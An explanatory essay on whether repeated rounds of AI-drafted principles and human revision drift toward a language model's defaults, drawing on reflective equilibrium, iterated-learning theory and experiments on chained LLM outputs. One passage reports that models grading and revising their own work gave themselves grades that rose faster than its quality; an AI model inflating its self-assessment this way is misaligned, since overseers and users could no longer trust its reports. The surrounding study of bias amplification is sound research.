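# Do repeated rounds of AI principle extraction and human revision drift toward the model's defaults?

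## Extracting principles from a person's judgments, round after round

Reflective equilibrium is a method of moral reasoning in which a person sets general principles beside judgments about particular cases and revises both until they fit each other. Most people who use it work alone. A large language model can now take over part of the labour: it reads someone's verdicts on a set of cases and drafts principles that would account for them, and the person then corrects the draft or changes some of the verdicts. One such exchange is an induce-and-revise cycle. (To induce, in this sense, is to reason from particular cases to a general rule.)

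*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) describes something close to a single cycle of extraction and revision. A chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4 asks people what they pay attention to when they make a difficult choice. It turns each person's answers into a "values card", a short statement of what matters to them, which they edit until satisfied. In the case study, 97% of participants arrived at a card, including people who had started with a slogan.

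When the output of one round becomes the input to the next, the process begins to resemble iterated learning, in which each learner learns from data produced by a previous learner, who learned the same way. Theory and experiment both suggest that material passed along like this comes to reflect the learners' starting assumptions. It is an open question whether this happens when one learner is a language model and the other is a person with her own views. If it does, many people who reflect with the same model might also end up with similar values.

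### One cycle, with ten promises

Suppose a person reads ten short cases in which keeping a promise would allow some harm. In one, a man has promised to attend his sister's wedding, but a sick colleague wants company that afternoon. In another, a woman has promised not to tell anyone that her friend has stopped taking her heart medication. The person decides that the promise should be kept in eight cases, including the wedding, and broken in two, including the medication case.

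The model reads the cases and the verdicts and writes, "Keep a promise unless breaking it would prevent harm to someone." The person sees that this is too loose, because she upheld the promise to the end in the sick colleague's case even though it meant a miserable afternoon for the colleague, which is a harm. She changes the sentence to "Keep a promise unless breaking it would prevent grave harm to someone's life or health." The model extracts again and writes, "Promises matter, but preventing serious harm comes first." This is close enough to her sentence that she may well accept it, but it drops the words about life and health, changes "grave" to "serious", and turns the exception into the main rule.

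*ConstitutionMaker* (2023) studied a tool for turning people's feedback on a chatbot into written principles. Participants sometimes struggled to find the right level of generality. Some wrote principles so loose that they had no effect on the conversation, and others wrote principles that applied too strictly to parts of it. A person who is unsure how general her own rule should be has reason to accept a fluent draft from the model, because it spares her the decision.

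### What the next round gets to read

The example leaves open what the model reads at the start of round two. There are at least three ways to arrange it.

The principle-only version carries just the edited sentence into the next round and drops the ten verdicts. The model works out what the sentence implies for a set of cases and extracts a principle from those implied verdicts. The person's views on weddings and heart medication therefore survive only as far as her wording captured them.

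In the revised-judgments version, the person rereads the ten cases with the new principle in mind and changes any verdict that no longer seems right. Perhaps she now thinks the man should skip the wedding. The next round then starts from seven verdicts for keeping the promise and three for breaking it, with no record that there were once eight for keeping it. Her first opinions affect that round only through the verdicts she left unchanged.

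In the original-judgments version, the model reads the same first ten verdicts in every round, along with the latest wording of the principle. The evidence therefore stays the same no matter how much the wording changes.

Philosophers have debated a similar choice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, a "narrow" equilibrium fits principles to a person's initial judgments, with only minor changes to those judgments. Catherine Elgin gives initial commitments a presumption in their favour, while Michael DePaul describes a radical form of the method in which they have no priority, so a person may undergo something like a conversion. The original-judgments version is close to narrow equilibrium, and the revised-judgments version allows such a conversion. The principle-only version has no obvious counterpart, because on the standard account a principle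 must fit judgments that the person actually holds.

### Where the procedure comes from

The moral half of the procedure goes back to John Rawls, who named reflective equilibrium in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Rawls wanted the method to begin from considered judgments, which people make when they are reasonably well informed, are not frightened or upset, and have nothing to gain from the answer. He also wanted the person to reflect on a wide range of principles and the arguments for them, ideally every principle her judgments could plausibly conform to. The cycle described above fits poorly with that last demand, because when a model drafts one sentence, the person edits that sentence and does not survey the alternatives unless somebody shows them to her.

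Later writers made the method more like a computation. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) traces attempts to formalize it to a 2021 model by Claus Beisbart and colleagues, which combines classical logic with optimization, and to later work by Finnur Dellsén, which adds an element of chance. *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment* (2025) proposes using the method to refine the values that developers give to language models, and counts it as an advantage that nobody has to specify those values perfectly at the start.

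The automated half comes from machine learning, where developers collect many human choices between two pieces of text. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) points out that such data record the choice but not the rationale. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) used a language model to propose principles that would explain the choices. It produced three-principle "personal constitutions" for two users who had given only nine and twelve judgments, which is about the scale of the promise example. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach by including the reasons people gave for their preferences. The loop adds a person who revises the extracted principles, and then repeats the extraction.

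### From retold stories to evolving languages

The theory behind the worry about repetition goes back to work the psychologist Frederic Bartlett published in 1932. He had people study a picture or a story and reproduce it from memory. The reproduction went to the next person, who did the same. Bartlett called this method serial reproduction. A sequence in which each output is the next input is a chain. Kirby, Griffiths and Smith (2014) recount in *Iterated learning and the evolution of language* that people imposed their expectations on what they recalled, and that a drawing might move toward a conventional way of depicting its subject.

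Bartlett also asked the same person to recall the same material repeatedly. *Bartlett revisited* compared the two methods using lists of words. Memory for the original words stayed constant when one person kept recalling the list, but declined markedly when the list passed from person to person. Recall of associated words that had never been on the list held steady in both conditions, so in the chain they made up a growing share of the words recalled. The induce-and-revise loop falls between the two set-ups, because the person remembers at least some of her reasons from one round to the next, while a model without a stored record of earlier rounds works only from the current text.

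Linguists rediscovered chains in the late 1990s. Simon Kirby wanted to know why human languages are compositional, meaning that a phrase gets its sense from its parts. In his computer simulations, each learner received some utterances, formed a hypothesis about the language behind them, and used it to produce utterances for the next learner. Each learner heard only a small sample of a very large language. This limit, called the bottleneck, favours languages with rules that a learner can pick up from few examples.

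Kirby and others later ran the process with people. The first participant learned random made-up labels for coloured moving shapes and then labelled the full set of pictures. Each later participant learned from only some of the previous participant's answers. By the tenth participant in one chain, the labels had acquired meaningful parts, though nobody had set out to design them. "Ne" stood for black, "ho" for a circle and "plo" for bouncing, so a black bouncing circle was a "nehoplo".

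Griffiths and Kalish (2007) worked out the mathematics in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*. They described each learner by a prior, the probability it assigns to each hypothesis before it sees the current data, and proved that under certain conditions the chain ends up reflecting that prior wherever it began. Their proof assumes that all the learners are alike, as do most models and experiments in the field. Smith (2025), in *Iterated Learning*, lists the behaviour of learners with different biases among the open questions. A person and a model taking turns form a mixed chain, one whose learners have different biases.

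### Drift and homogenization

When the verdicts on the ten promises leave the choice of principle open, a language model will favour some principles and wordings over others. These tendencies are the model defaults. In the example, using "serious harm" instead of "grave harm to someone's life or health" might be one of them.

Drift is movement of the stated principles away from the person's first judgments over the rounds, whatever the cause. A person who thinks hard about the wedding case and changes her mind produces drift too, and Rawls might see that as the method working as intended. Drift toward the model's defaults is the troubling kind, but comparing the first and last principles is not enough to distinguish the two.

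Homogenization is a fall in the differences between people's values. Suppose one person upholds eight promises in ten and another upholds four. If they move to seven and three, both have shifted but the gap between them is unchanged. If they move to six and five, the gap shrinks from four to one. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025) describes a loop that could narrow the gap, in which models favour common patterns of language and ideas, people write and think with the models, and the patterns begin to shape how people express themselves. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) adds that models in turn learn from what people write, and raises the concern that this cycle entrenches existing beliefs, including false ones, at the expense of diversity.

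### The example in numbers

The promise case is easier to follow over many rounds if a single number replaces the sentence stating the principle. The principle then becomes a rate, the share of such conflicts in which the promise should prevail. All the numbers here are invented. The person upholds the promise in 8 of 10 conflicts, so her rate is 80%.

Before the model reads any of her verdicts, its expected rate of promises standing is 3 in 10. That rate has the weight of ten cases, as if the model had already seen ten conflicts in which three promises stood and seven gave way. Statisticians write this as a Beta(3,7) prior, where 3 and 7 are the imagined counts, their sum is the weight, and 3 divided by that sum is the expected rate. Florencia Reali and Thomas Griffiths used Beta priors in a 2009 study of iterated learning, which *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) cites as an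 extension of the original result.

To learn from the person's verdicts the model adds her counts to its own. Three plus eight promises upheld makes 11, seven plus two broken makes 9, and the model's new expectation is

11 / (11 + 9) = 55%.

From an observed rate of 80%, the model estimated 55%. Its own starting expectation was 30%, so this one step moved the rate 25 of the 50 percentage points between her view and that expectation. A participant's pull is the share of the gap to its own expectation that it closes in one step, here one half. With the prior fixed, the bottleneck determines the size of the pull. If she had judged a hundred cases and upheld eighty, the same prior would have given 83 out of 110, or about 75%. The rate would then have moved less than 5 of the 50 points toward 30%, a pull of one eleventh.

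This can be useful even if no language model contains a Beta distribution. The prior represents a tendency that an experimenter would have to measure from outside the model. The single rate omits a lot, most importantly which promises the person would break. Someone who breaks two trivial promises and someone who breaks two solemn ones both score 80%.

### The argument

The worry can now take the form of an argument with five premises.

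1. The model has a stable prior over principles. It favours the same ones in every round, whoever the person is.
2. Each round sees little beyond the last round's output.
3. The person resists weakly. When a draft departs from her view, she restores only a small part of the difference.
4. The person and the model run enough rounds for small shifts to add up.
5. Many people use the same model.

Premises 1 to 4 are supposed to imply that one person's stated principles end up close to the model's defaults, more or less regardless of her initial judgments. Premise 5 extends the conclusion to a population. If the defaults are the same for everyone, people who started far apart end up close together. The original-judgments version of the loop is designed so that premise 2 does not hold, and a person who restores "life or health" each time the model drops it is a counterexample to premise 3.

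## Why a chain of learners drifts to its learners' prior

The worry about drift is simplest to explain when the person approves every principle the model drafts. Suppose she does this in the principle-only version of the loop, with ten implied verdicts in each round. After the first round, the model is reading its own output. If it keeps no record of earlier rounds, it acts as a new learner in each round, with the same prior as before. This is very nearly the situation Griffiths and Kalish analysed.

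### The theorem and its proof

In their model a hypothesis, h, is a candidate explanation, such as a language or a moral principle. The data, d, are what a learner sees, such as a few sentences or ten verdicts. Each learner has a prior p(h) and a likelihood p(d|h), which is the probability that hypothesis h would produce data d. Bayes' rule combines them into the posterior p(h|d), the probability of the hypothesis once the data are in:

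p(h|d) = p(d|h) p(h) / p(d)

Here p(d) is the probability of the data averaged over all hypotheses, with each hypothesis weighted by its prior.

Each learner draws one hypothesis at random from her posterior, so if a hypothesis has a posterior probability of 70%, she picks it 70% of the time. She uses that hypothesis to produce data for the next learner. The theorem is that as the chain gets longer, the probability that a learner holds hypothesis h approaches its prior probability p(h), whatever data the first learner saw.

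The main part of the proof shows that if one learner holds each hypothesis h with its prior probability p(h), the next learner does too.

1. Her data then follow p(d), because p(d) is by definition what comes of drawing a hypothesis from the prior and data from the hypothesis.
2. The next learner therefore sees d with probability p(d) and picks h with probability p(h|d). Her overall chance of picking h is the sum of p(h|d) p(d) over every possible d.
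3. By Bayes' rule, p(h|d) p(d) equals p(d|h) p(h). The sum is therefore p(h) times the sum of p(d|h) over every possible d.
4. The probabilities of all the data sets that one hypothesis could produce add up to 1, which leaves p(h).

So the next learner's hypothesis also follows the prior, as does every later learner's. A distribution that a chain reproduces from one learner to the next is called its stationary distribution.

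It remains to show that a chain starting from another distribution converges to the prior. Each learner's hypothesis depends on the past only through the previous learner's, so the sequence is a Markov chain. By a standard result, a Markov chain with finitely many hypotheses converges to a single stationary distribution from any starting point if it can get from every hypothesis to every other and does not cycle through them with a fixed period.

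Statisticians use the same procedure, called Gibbs sampling, to draw from a joint distribution of two quantities. They redraw each quantity in turn, given the current value of the other. Repeatedly drawing a hypothesis h from p(h|d) and then data d from p(d|h) is a Gibbs sampler for the joint distribution p(d,h) = p(d|h) p(h), in which each hypothesis has its prior probability p(h). Statisticians want the samples to stop depending on the starting point, but in an induce-and-revise loop the starting point is the person's moral judgments.

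Griffiths and Kalish also explain the result informally. The first data set is a single piece of information, whereas the prior acts in every round. They suggest thinking of the prior as the amount of evidence a learner would need before adopting a hypothesis. The prior need not be innate or even a belief, since anything that makes a hypothesis easier to reach contributes to it, including experience with other material and limits on memory.

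### Two rules, worked by hand

A small case shows the theorem at work. Let there be just two principles about promises that conflict with preventing harm. Under the strict rule the promise stands in 90% of conflicts, and under the loose rule it stands in 40%. Every learner's prior gives the strict rule 40% and the loose rule 60%. Each passes a single verdict to the next. (The numbers are invented.)

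The overall probability of the verdict "the promise stands" is 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.60. A learner who sees this verdict gives the strict rule a posterior of 0.36 / 0.60, or 60%. The opposite verdict has probability 0.40, and a learner who sees it gives the strict rule a posterior of 0.04 / 0.40, or 10%.

A learner who holds the strict rule passes on "stands" nine times in ten, and the next learner then picks the strict rule with probability 0.6. One time in ten she passes on "gives way", and that probability is 0.1. Overall, the next learner also picks the strict rule with probability 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.55. A learner who holds the loose rule passes on "stands" with probability 0.4, so the next learner picks the strict rule with probability 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.30.

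| Current learner holds | Next learner picks strict | Next learner picks loose |
|---|---|---|
| Strict rule | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Loose rule | 0.30 | 0.70 |

In the long run, the chain must leave the strict rule as often as it enters it. If s is the strict rule's long-run share, then 0.45 × s = 0.30 × (1 − s), which gives s = 0.40, the strict rule's prior probability.

The chain converges quickly to a 40% probability of holding the strict rule. If the first learner holds the strict rule, the probabilities that the next three hold it are 55%, 43.8%, and 40.9%. If the first learner holds the loose rule, they are 30%, 37.5%, and 39.4%. Each step leaves a quarter of the remaining gap. This fraction is the table's second eigenvalue, which equals the difference between the two entries in the "strict" column, 0.55 − 0.30. The closer it is to 1, the more slowly the chain converges.

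The example also shows how convergence can fail. If the strict rule upheld every promise and the loose rule upheld none, a learner could identify the rule with certainty from one verdict, and whichever rule came first would last forever. Griffiths and Kalish call such a state a sink. In their two-language example, any overlap between the languages or any chance of speaker error rules out sinks.

### How fast the promises go

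The running example from the previous section has a range of possible rates instead of two rules. Reali and Griffiths (2009), in *The evolution of frequency distributions*, studied this kind of chain for learners who estimate how often each of two words goes with an object. The speed of the drift toward the prior follows directly from their formula for the posterior mean.

Take a Beta(a,b) prior, whose average is m = a / (a + b), and let each round pass on n verdicts, of which a share r uphold the promise. After reading them, the learner's average expectation is

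(a + n r) / (a + b + n).

Subtracting m from this gives

n / (a + b + n) × (r − m).

The learner draws a rate from the posterior and uses it to produce n new verdicts. On average, the share of those verdicts that uphold the promise equals the expectation just calculated. Each round therefore multiplies the expected distance from the prior's average by n / (a + b + n). The pull is 1 minus this factor, or (a + b) / (a + b + n).

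With the Beta(3,7) prior and ten verdicts the factor is 10/20, and the expected share of promises upheld halves its distance from 30% each time:

| Round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected share upheld | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.425 | 0.363 | 0.331 | 0.316 |

A person who starts out upholding eight promises in ten and approves whatever comes back would, after three rounds, endorse a principle that upholds fewer than four in ten on average. No change after the first round is large, which may be part of why she keeps approving.

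If each round passes on a hundred verdicts, the pull is only one eleventh. The expected share would still be about 61% after five rounds, and the gap would take roughly seven rounds to halve. More data per round slows the drift but leaves the endpoint at 30%. For someone who plans to stop after four or five rounds, the speed of the drift matters much more than its endpoint.

Diaconis, Khare and Saloff-Coste (2008), in *Gibbs Sampling, Exponential Families and Orthogonal Polynomials*, calculated how fast the whole distribution, not just its average, converges under a uniform prior, which treats all rates as equally likely. Their factor is 1 − 2/(n + 2), which matches the formula above when a and b are both 1. They measured distance by total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event. With 100 items per round and a start at 100 out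 of 100, the distance from the stationary distribution was still more than 0.18 after 50 rounds but below 0.02 after 200. In general, the number of rounds needed grows in proportion to n.

The expected path would be the same if the model always reported its average expectation (55% in the first round) instead of picking its rate at random, but the long-run spread around 30% would differ. Reali and Griffiths point out that a chain of such learners is mathematically the same as the Wright–Fisher model in population genetics, which describes how gene frequencies drift by chance while mutation keeps shifting them.

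### A chain that keeps moving

The theorem concerns a distribution, so the 30% that the table of promises approaches is an average over many chains, or over a long stretch of one chain. A single chain of samplers does not settle at 30% or any other value.

*Model 16*, an online tutorial on Bayesian iterated learning, includes a simulated chain of twenty learners with a uniform prior and ten observations each. The number of observations showing the first of two grammatical forms was 8, 9, 5, 7, 3, 2, 7, 2, 5, 0 for the first ten learners, and it did not settle over the next ten. The Beta(3,7) prior keeps the counts in a narrower range, but even after a thousand rounds the number of promises upheld would typically be about two above or below three. In roughly one round in fifty it would be eight or more, matching or exceeding the person's original count by chance alone.

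The chain can also seldom be near the prior's average. Reali and Griffiths consider priors that put most of their weight on the extremes, so that a learner expects one word to be used nearly always and the other hardly ever, without favouring either. The average of such a prior is one half, but a chain that begins with a word used five times out of ten usually ends up near zero or ten. A model biased toward exceptionless principles might similarly push a person's mixed verdicts to one extreme or the other. Some runs would end in "always keep promises" and others in "never let a promise stand in the way of preventing harm", and an average over the runs would hide both.

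When learners see a lot of data in each round, the chain can drift so slowly that it seems to have stopped. Griffiths and Kalish (2005), in *A Bayesian View of Language Evolution by Iterated Learning*, simulated chains with 260 possible languages. Four were compositional, and the other 256 paired utterances with meanings arbitrarily. They gave the four compositional languages half of the total prior probability. Whether learners saw one, three or ten examples, the distribution of languages over 10,000 steps matched the prior. With ten examples, though, a single language could dominate for hundreds of steps before the chain left it. When they cut the compositional languages' share of the prior to 1%, those languages did not emerge.

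They also warn that many earlier simulations ended when the language reached a steady state, although a chain that can move from any hypothesis to any other should never reach one. Someone who runs the loop until the principle stops changing might likewise have stopped during one of the chain's long pauses.

### Learners who pick the likeliest hypothesis

So far the learners have drawn hypotheses at random from the posterior. If they instead always choose the hypothesis with the highest posterior probability, the prior no longer determines the outcome by itself.

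In Griffiths and Kalish's two-language example, suppose that the languages agree about half of all objects, speakers make errors 5% of the time, each learner hears one utterance, and the prior gives the first language 60%. In the long run, learners who sample speak the first language 60% of the time. By Griffiths and Kalish's formula, learners who maximize speak it about 95% of the time. When an utterance is about an object on which the languages agree, it doesn't help the learner tell which language the speaker is using, so a sampler picks the first language 60% of the time, while a maximizer always picks it. The result for maximizers is the same for any prior between 50% and 95% in favour of the first language.

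Kirby, Dowman and Griffiths (2007) concluded in *Innateness and culture in the evolution of language* that cultural transmission can turn weak biases into strong regularities. According to Smith (2009), in *Iterated learning in populations of Bayesian agents*, their chains exaggerated biases more when learners had less data. This makes sense, since the prior settles more choices when data are scarce. The exaggeration also makes it unsafe to infer the strength of a bias from the outcome. According to *Simplicity and Specificity in Language* (2016), even a property found in nearly every language might come from only a faint preference in learners. Similarly, if a maximizing model led many people to one principle, that would be poor evidence that the model strongly favoured it.

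Chains of maximizers do not always exaggerate the prior. Ferdinand and Zuidema (2009), in *Thomas' theorem meets Bayes' rule*, gave simulated learners three hypotheses with priors of 70%, 20% and 10%. Samplers reproduced those shares to within about a percentage point. Maximizers held the three hypotheses equally often when each learner saw one item, but the shares became 83%, 15% and 3% when each saw two. These figures follow if each hypothesis produces its own characteristic item 80% of the time, as in a set of hypotheses that the paper uses elsewhere. In that case, one item always outweighs the prior. Two items can conflict, and the prior then breaks the tie, so the extra item increases the prior's influence.

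In the example of the strict and loose rules, a maximizer who sees "stands" picks the strict rule, because its posterior is 60%, and one who sees "gives way" picks the loose rule. A chain holding the strict rule switches to the loose one one time in ten, and a chain holding the loose rule switches back four times in ten. In the long run the chain therefore holds the strict rule 80% of the time, although the prior favours the loose one. The choice of learner hardly matters in the ten-promise example, where a maximizing model would drift toward 25%, the peak of the Beta(3,7) prior, and a sampling model toward 30%, the prior's mean.

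### Nine generations of students

These results concern idealized learners. Psychologists tested the prediction on people, with 288 undergraduates at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette. The students had to predict the height of one bar from the width of another, and earlier research had found that people expect such relationships to be straight lines that slope upward. In each trial, a blue bar appeared on a screen and the student moved a slider to set the height of a red bar. During the 50 training trials, a yellow bar then showed the correct height. The 50 test trials that followed gave no feedback, and half of them used widths the student had not seen before.

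The students formed 32 chains of nine. Each student's test answers became the next student's training examples, though none of them knew it. The first student in each chain learned one of four relationships between width and height: a rising line, a falling line, a U-shaped curve or a random pairing. Eight chains started with each relationship.

Within a few generations, 28 of the 32 chains reached a rising line. Three others ended with a falling line, and one had not settled by the ninth student. Falling lines appeared at some point in eleven chains, including all eight that began with one. A chain of samplers should produce roughly this result if people's prior puts most of its weight on rising lines and a little on falling ones. The match is loose because nine generations are too few to map a stationary distribution. The experiment also could not establish whether the students were sampling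 or maximizing.

Reali and Griffiths later ran word-learning experiments that are more relevant to checking a model for defaults. They found no sign in a single generation that people preferred to use one word consistently for an object, but the preference was unmistakable after a few generations. One extraction that looks faithful is therefore weak evidence that a model has no defaults, because a bias too small to notice in one round can still determine the result after ten.

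The students had no stake in the height of a red bar and no earlier opinion about it. A person who has thought about promises has a stake in them and an opinion about them. The experiment therefore supports the prediction for learners who start with neither, and the model is closer to that position than she is.

### What the theorem requires

The proof requires all learners to have the same prior; otherwise, the cancellation in its third step fails. A person who revises the model's drafts by her own standards breaks this condition, and *Interindividual Variation Refuses to Go Away* (2021) cites work in which learners with stronger biases had more influence in such mixed chains. The proof also requires each learner to see only the previous learner's output, so the theorem doesn't cover the original-judgments version of the loop either.

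Another condition is that the learners have the right likelihood, meaning they know how their data were generated. This could easily fail in moral cases. If the person includes the medication case because it is an exception, a model that treats her ten cases as a random sample will overestimate how often she thinks promises should be broken. The error would recur whenever she chose cases this way, even if the model had a better prior.

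The theorem also assumes that each learner learns from a single predecessor. Smith tested the effect of relaxing that assumption in a simulated population so large that chance plays no part. Learners chose between two grammars, with a prior of 60% on the first, and speakers produced the wrong form 5% of the time. Each learner heard three utterances and then sampled one grammar from the posterior. When all three utterances came from one speaker, the first grammar's share settled at 60%, as the theorem implies. When each utterance could come from a different speaker and the grammars began equally common, the first grammar's share rose to 98.3%.

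This happens because these learners must pick one grammar to explain what may be a mixture. Suppose a learner hears two utterances typical of the second grammar and one typical of the first. Each utterance is 19 times as likely under its own grammar as under the other, since 0.95 / 0.05 = 19. The utterance typical of the first grammar cancels one of the other two, which leaves odds of 19 to 1 for the second grammar. After accounting for a prior that favors the first grammar, the learner still gives the second a probability of about 93%. When every learner turns a two-to-one majority into near certainty like this, the more common grammar becomes even more common.

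More data now make the outcome more lopsided. With two utterances per learner, the first grammar's share settled at 82.2%, and with five, at 99.8%. The strength of the prior had almost no effect. A prior of just 51% led to a share of 97.8% when learners heard three utterances. The starting point, which is irrelevant under the theorem, now mattered. With three utterances and a 60% prior, the first grammar became dominant only if at least about 45% of the population used it at the start. Below that, the other grammar became dominant, even though the learners' prior disfavoured it.

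Ferdinand and Zuidema found the same departure from the prior in small populations and trace it to the condition about likelihoods. Data from two people with different hypotheses follow a blend of the two, and no single hypothesis available to the learner describes that blend. Smith suggests that learners who understood that their data might come from several people could restore the original result, but he did not model such learners.

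A loop could have the same problem if the model had to state one principle for verdicts pooled from several people. If six of them mostly uphold promises and four mostly do not, a model fitting a single rule to all the verdicts may return the majority's rule almost unchanged. The draft would then omit the other four's view, even if the model's prior had favoured it.

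## What language models do when fed their own output

The theorem describes an idealized learner. A language model has no explicit prior and was not designed to apply Bayes' rule, so it takes experiments to find out whether a chain of its outputs converges in the same way.

In some experiments, the model's weights (the numbers that training produced) stay fixed and only the text changes from round to round. *Lost Before Translation* (2026) passes texts through 100 such rounds before people read them, and only the text carries over from one round to the next. In other experiments, researchers retrain the model on its own output, so the model changes too. The fixed-weight experiments are the better guide to what happens when a person spends an evening working out her principles with a deployed chatbot, because the chatbot's weights usually stay the same throughout.

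### GPT-4 in the learner's place

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, gave GPT-4 tasks that psychologists had already used to estimate people's priors. In one, GPT-4 predicted how long a man would live from his current age. If it answered 80, a program picked a random age between 1 and 80 for the next prompt. Other tasks concerned coin flips, or how strongly a protein switches a gene on or off. Each task had 100 chains of 12 rounds. The temperature, which controls how much chance enters the model's choice of words, was 1.

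Zhu and Griffiths estimated how many rounds each kind of chain took to converge:

| Task | Rounds |
|---|---|
| Coin flips | 1 |
| Male lifespan | 2 |
| Cake baking time | 3 |
| Film running time | 5 |
| Protein that switches a gene on | 7 |
| Protein that switches a gene off | 8 |
| Reign of a pharaoh | 8 |
| Length of a poem | 10 |
| Film takings | 11 |

The lifespan chains started from 150 years and the film chains from takings of $3 billion, but neither starting value had a visible effect by the end. The final distributions mostly resembled people's. Pharaohs' reigns were an exception, because people tend to overestimate them and GPT-4 gave more realistic figures.

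If a chain ends at the model's prior, the endpoint should also help predict the model's answers outside the chain. Zhu and Griffiths tested this for the gene task. For proteins that switch a gene on, predictions from the chain's endpoint correlated with GPT-4's separate judgments at 0.86, but predictions from a uniform prior did almost as well, at 0.85. For proteins that switch a gene off, the correlations were 0.79 for the endpoint and 0.72 for the uniform prior, although the uniform prior had a slightly smaller average error. These results only modestly support calling the endpoint a prior.

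GPT-4 also did only half the work, because the program produced the data for each new round, so the data always followed the rule the theorem assumes. In the principle-only version of the loop, the model also has to work out the verdicts, and any mistakes it makes there would enter the chain.

In the coin task, GPT-4 saw the outcome of ten flips and predicted the number of heads in another hundred. The chains started at 30%, 50% or 70% heads and drifted outward until most were near 0% or 100%, forming a U-shaped distribution. This gradual drift is hard to reconcile with the estimate that chains converge in one round. Reali and Griffiths had found similar chains in people learning words. If the U shape reflects GPT-4's prior, then under that prior nearly every coin lands the same way every time.

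### The same U shape without a prior

Cui and Yu (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*, offered a simpler explanation. Suppose the model just repeats the share of heads it sees, so that after seven heads in ten flips it predicts 70 in a hundred. Such a model has a pull of zero, but the next ten flips are still random and might include eight heads or six. Sooner or later a round comes up all heads or all tails. The model then predicts the same result for all hundred flips, and every later flip lands that way.

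Every chain eventually gets trapped at all heads or all tails. The expected share of heads never changes, so the fraction of chains that end at all heads equals the starting share of heads. Chains that start at 50% split evenly between the two. With ten flips per round and Zhu and Griffiths's starting values, more than half of the chains would be trapped by the twelfth round.

This matters for the promise example because the drift doesn't come from the model's defaults. Suppose a model starts with the person's 80% rate of favoring keeping the promise, and in each round draws ten new verdicts at the rate it found in the previous ten. Of a hundred such chains, about eighty would end at "always keep a promise" and about twenty at "never keep one".

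To distinguish a prior from an echo, Cui and Yu varied the starting value, which should affect where a chain ends only if the chain is an echo. Results on the coin task varied across the six models they tried. GPT-4o-mini behaved like an echo, and its share of all-heads endings matched the formula. For Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B, the endings did not depend on the starting value, but none of these models produced a U-shaped distribution. The two Claude models settled around 50% heads, and Llama settled lower.

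GPT-4o ended at all heads nearly every time. It avoided predicting zero heads, which removed one of the traps, so the chains continued until they reached the other. The smallest model, Gemma 2 2B, had the opposite tendency. A tendency that appears only in a rare situation can therefore determine where a whole chain ends. In the same way, a model that repeated people's rates accurately but would never write "never keep a promise" could move everyone to "always".

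On the lifespan task, all six models' predictions stopped depending on the starting values. None of the models simply repeated the age it was given, which would have meant predicting that each man dies at his present age.

If the endpoint depends on the start, nobody should read it as a prior. If it doesn't, the model may be sampling from its posterior, but a model that always picks the most likely hypothesis can also reach the same endpoint from different starts. Cui and Yu tested two tasks on models from 2024 and did not include GPT-4 itself, so it remains unclear which explanation fits the original U.

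### Rules about a light

Ren, Guo and colleagues analysed learners who always choose the likeliest hypothesis in *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution* (2024). They argue that a chain of such learners ends up holding a single hypothesis at a peak of the prior. This cannot be true of every chain, because in the earlier example of the strict and loose rules, a learner of this kind saw one verdict per round and kept switching between the rules forever. The result is best taken as a prediction about chains with richer data, and Ren and colleagues tested it on several models.

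Their main experiment resembles the principle-only loop more closely than the coin task does, because the model writes both the rule and the cases. The model reads a few examples, each recording which objects were placed near a light and whether the light came on. It then writes a rule that labels each of five objects "on", "off" or "undetermined", so there are 243 possible rules. From that rule, it makes up new examples for the next round. Over the rounds, the model's uncertainty about the rule fell almost to zero, and it fell faster at lower temperatures.

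Ren and colleagues could not measure the prior directly, since the model needs at least one example before it can state a rule. Instead, they planted a bias by renaming one of the objects "screen" and adding an irrelevant instruction to turn off the screen after the experiment. The chains moved toward rules that label the screen "off", and stronger versions of this hint made them move faster. When the examples did little to contradict the bias, five of the six versions made such rules nearly certain by the end.

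They then tried to limit the drift by checking drafts against the original examples. Each chain started from eight examples that fitted two rules equally well, one with the screen "off" and one without. Without checks, the final rule explained on average between 4.8 and 6.4 of the eight examples, depending on the model. When an outside program checked each draft against the original eight and the model revised it, the range rose to between 6.5 and 7.7. But the share of final rules with the screen "off" did not fall for any of the four models, and for three of them it rose by ten or twenty percentage points. Because the original examples fitted both rules, the planted bias still determined whether the final rule had the screen "off".

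A model that checks its own drafts is a less reliable safeguard than an outside program. In the light experiment, self-checking improved the fit to the original examples somewhat less than the outside program did. *Pride and Prejudice* (2024) had models grade and revise their own work for up to ten rounds, and found that the grades they gave themselves rose much faster than the quality of the work.

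Amplification also occurs when nobody states a rule. Ren and colleagues had a model invent acronyms over repeated rounds, starting from a list of twenty. When four of the initial acronyms spelled common words, 94% did by the end. When two did, the final figure was 44%. Models are known to favour common words, and the repeated rounds amplified that tendency.

### The telephone game

Most principles are sentences, and a chain can change a sentence in many ways at once. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) passed twenty scientific abstracts, news articles and social media comments through fifty rounds with six models. In the most constrained task, the model had to rephrase the text without changing its meaning. In the other two, it wrote a new text inspired by the one it received, or continued that text. They scored each result for toxicity (rude or disrespectful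 language), positivity, reading difficulty and length.

One starting text was a furious message to someone who had sneered at the writer's service in Vietnam. After GPT-3.5 had rephrased it fifty times, the writer still ended the friendship, but politely, and accused the other person of a "lack of empathy". After fifty rounds of continuation, the text was a tribute to a dead friend whose "laughter and light" would never fade.

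Perez and colleagues describe such movement in terms of attractors, states toward which chains tend to move from many different starting points. To find one, they plot the score of each final text against the score of its starting text and fit a straight line with intercept I and slope s. If the final score were fed in as a new start, the same line would predict the score after another fifty rounds, and so on. As long as s is between −1 and 1, these predictions approach

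I / (1 − s),

which is the attractor's position. Its strength is 1 − s. At a slope of zero, every chain ends in the same place and the strength is 1.

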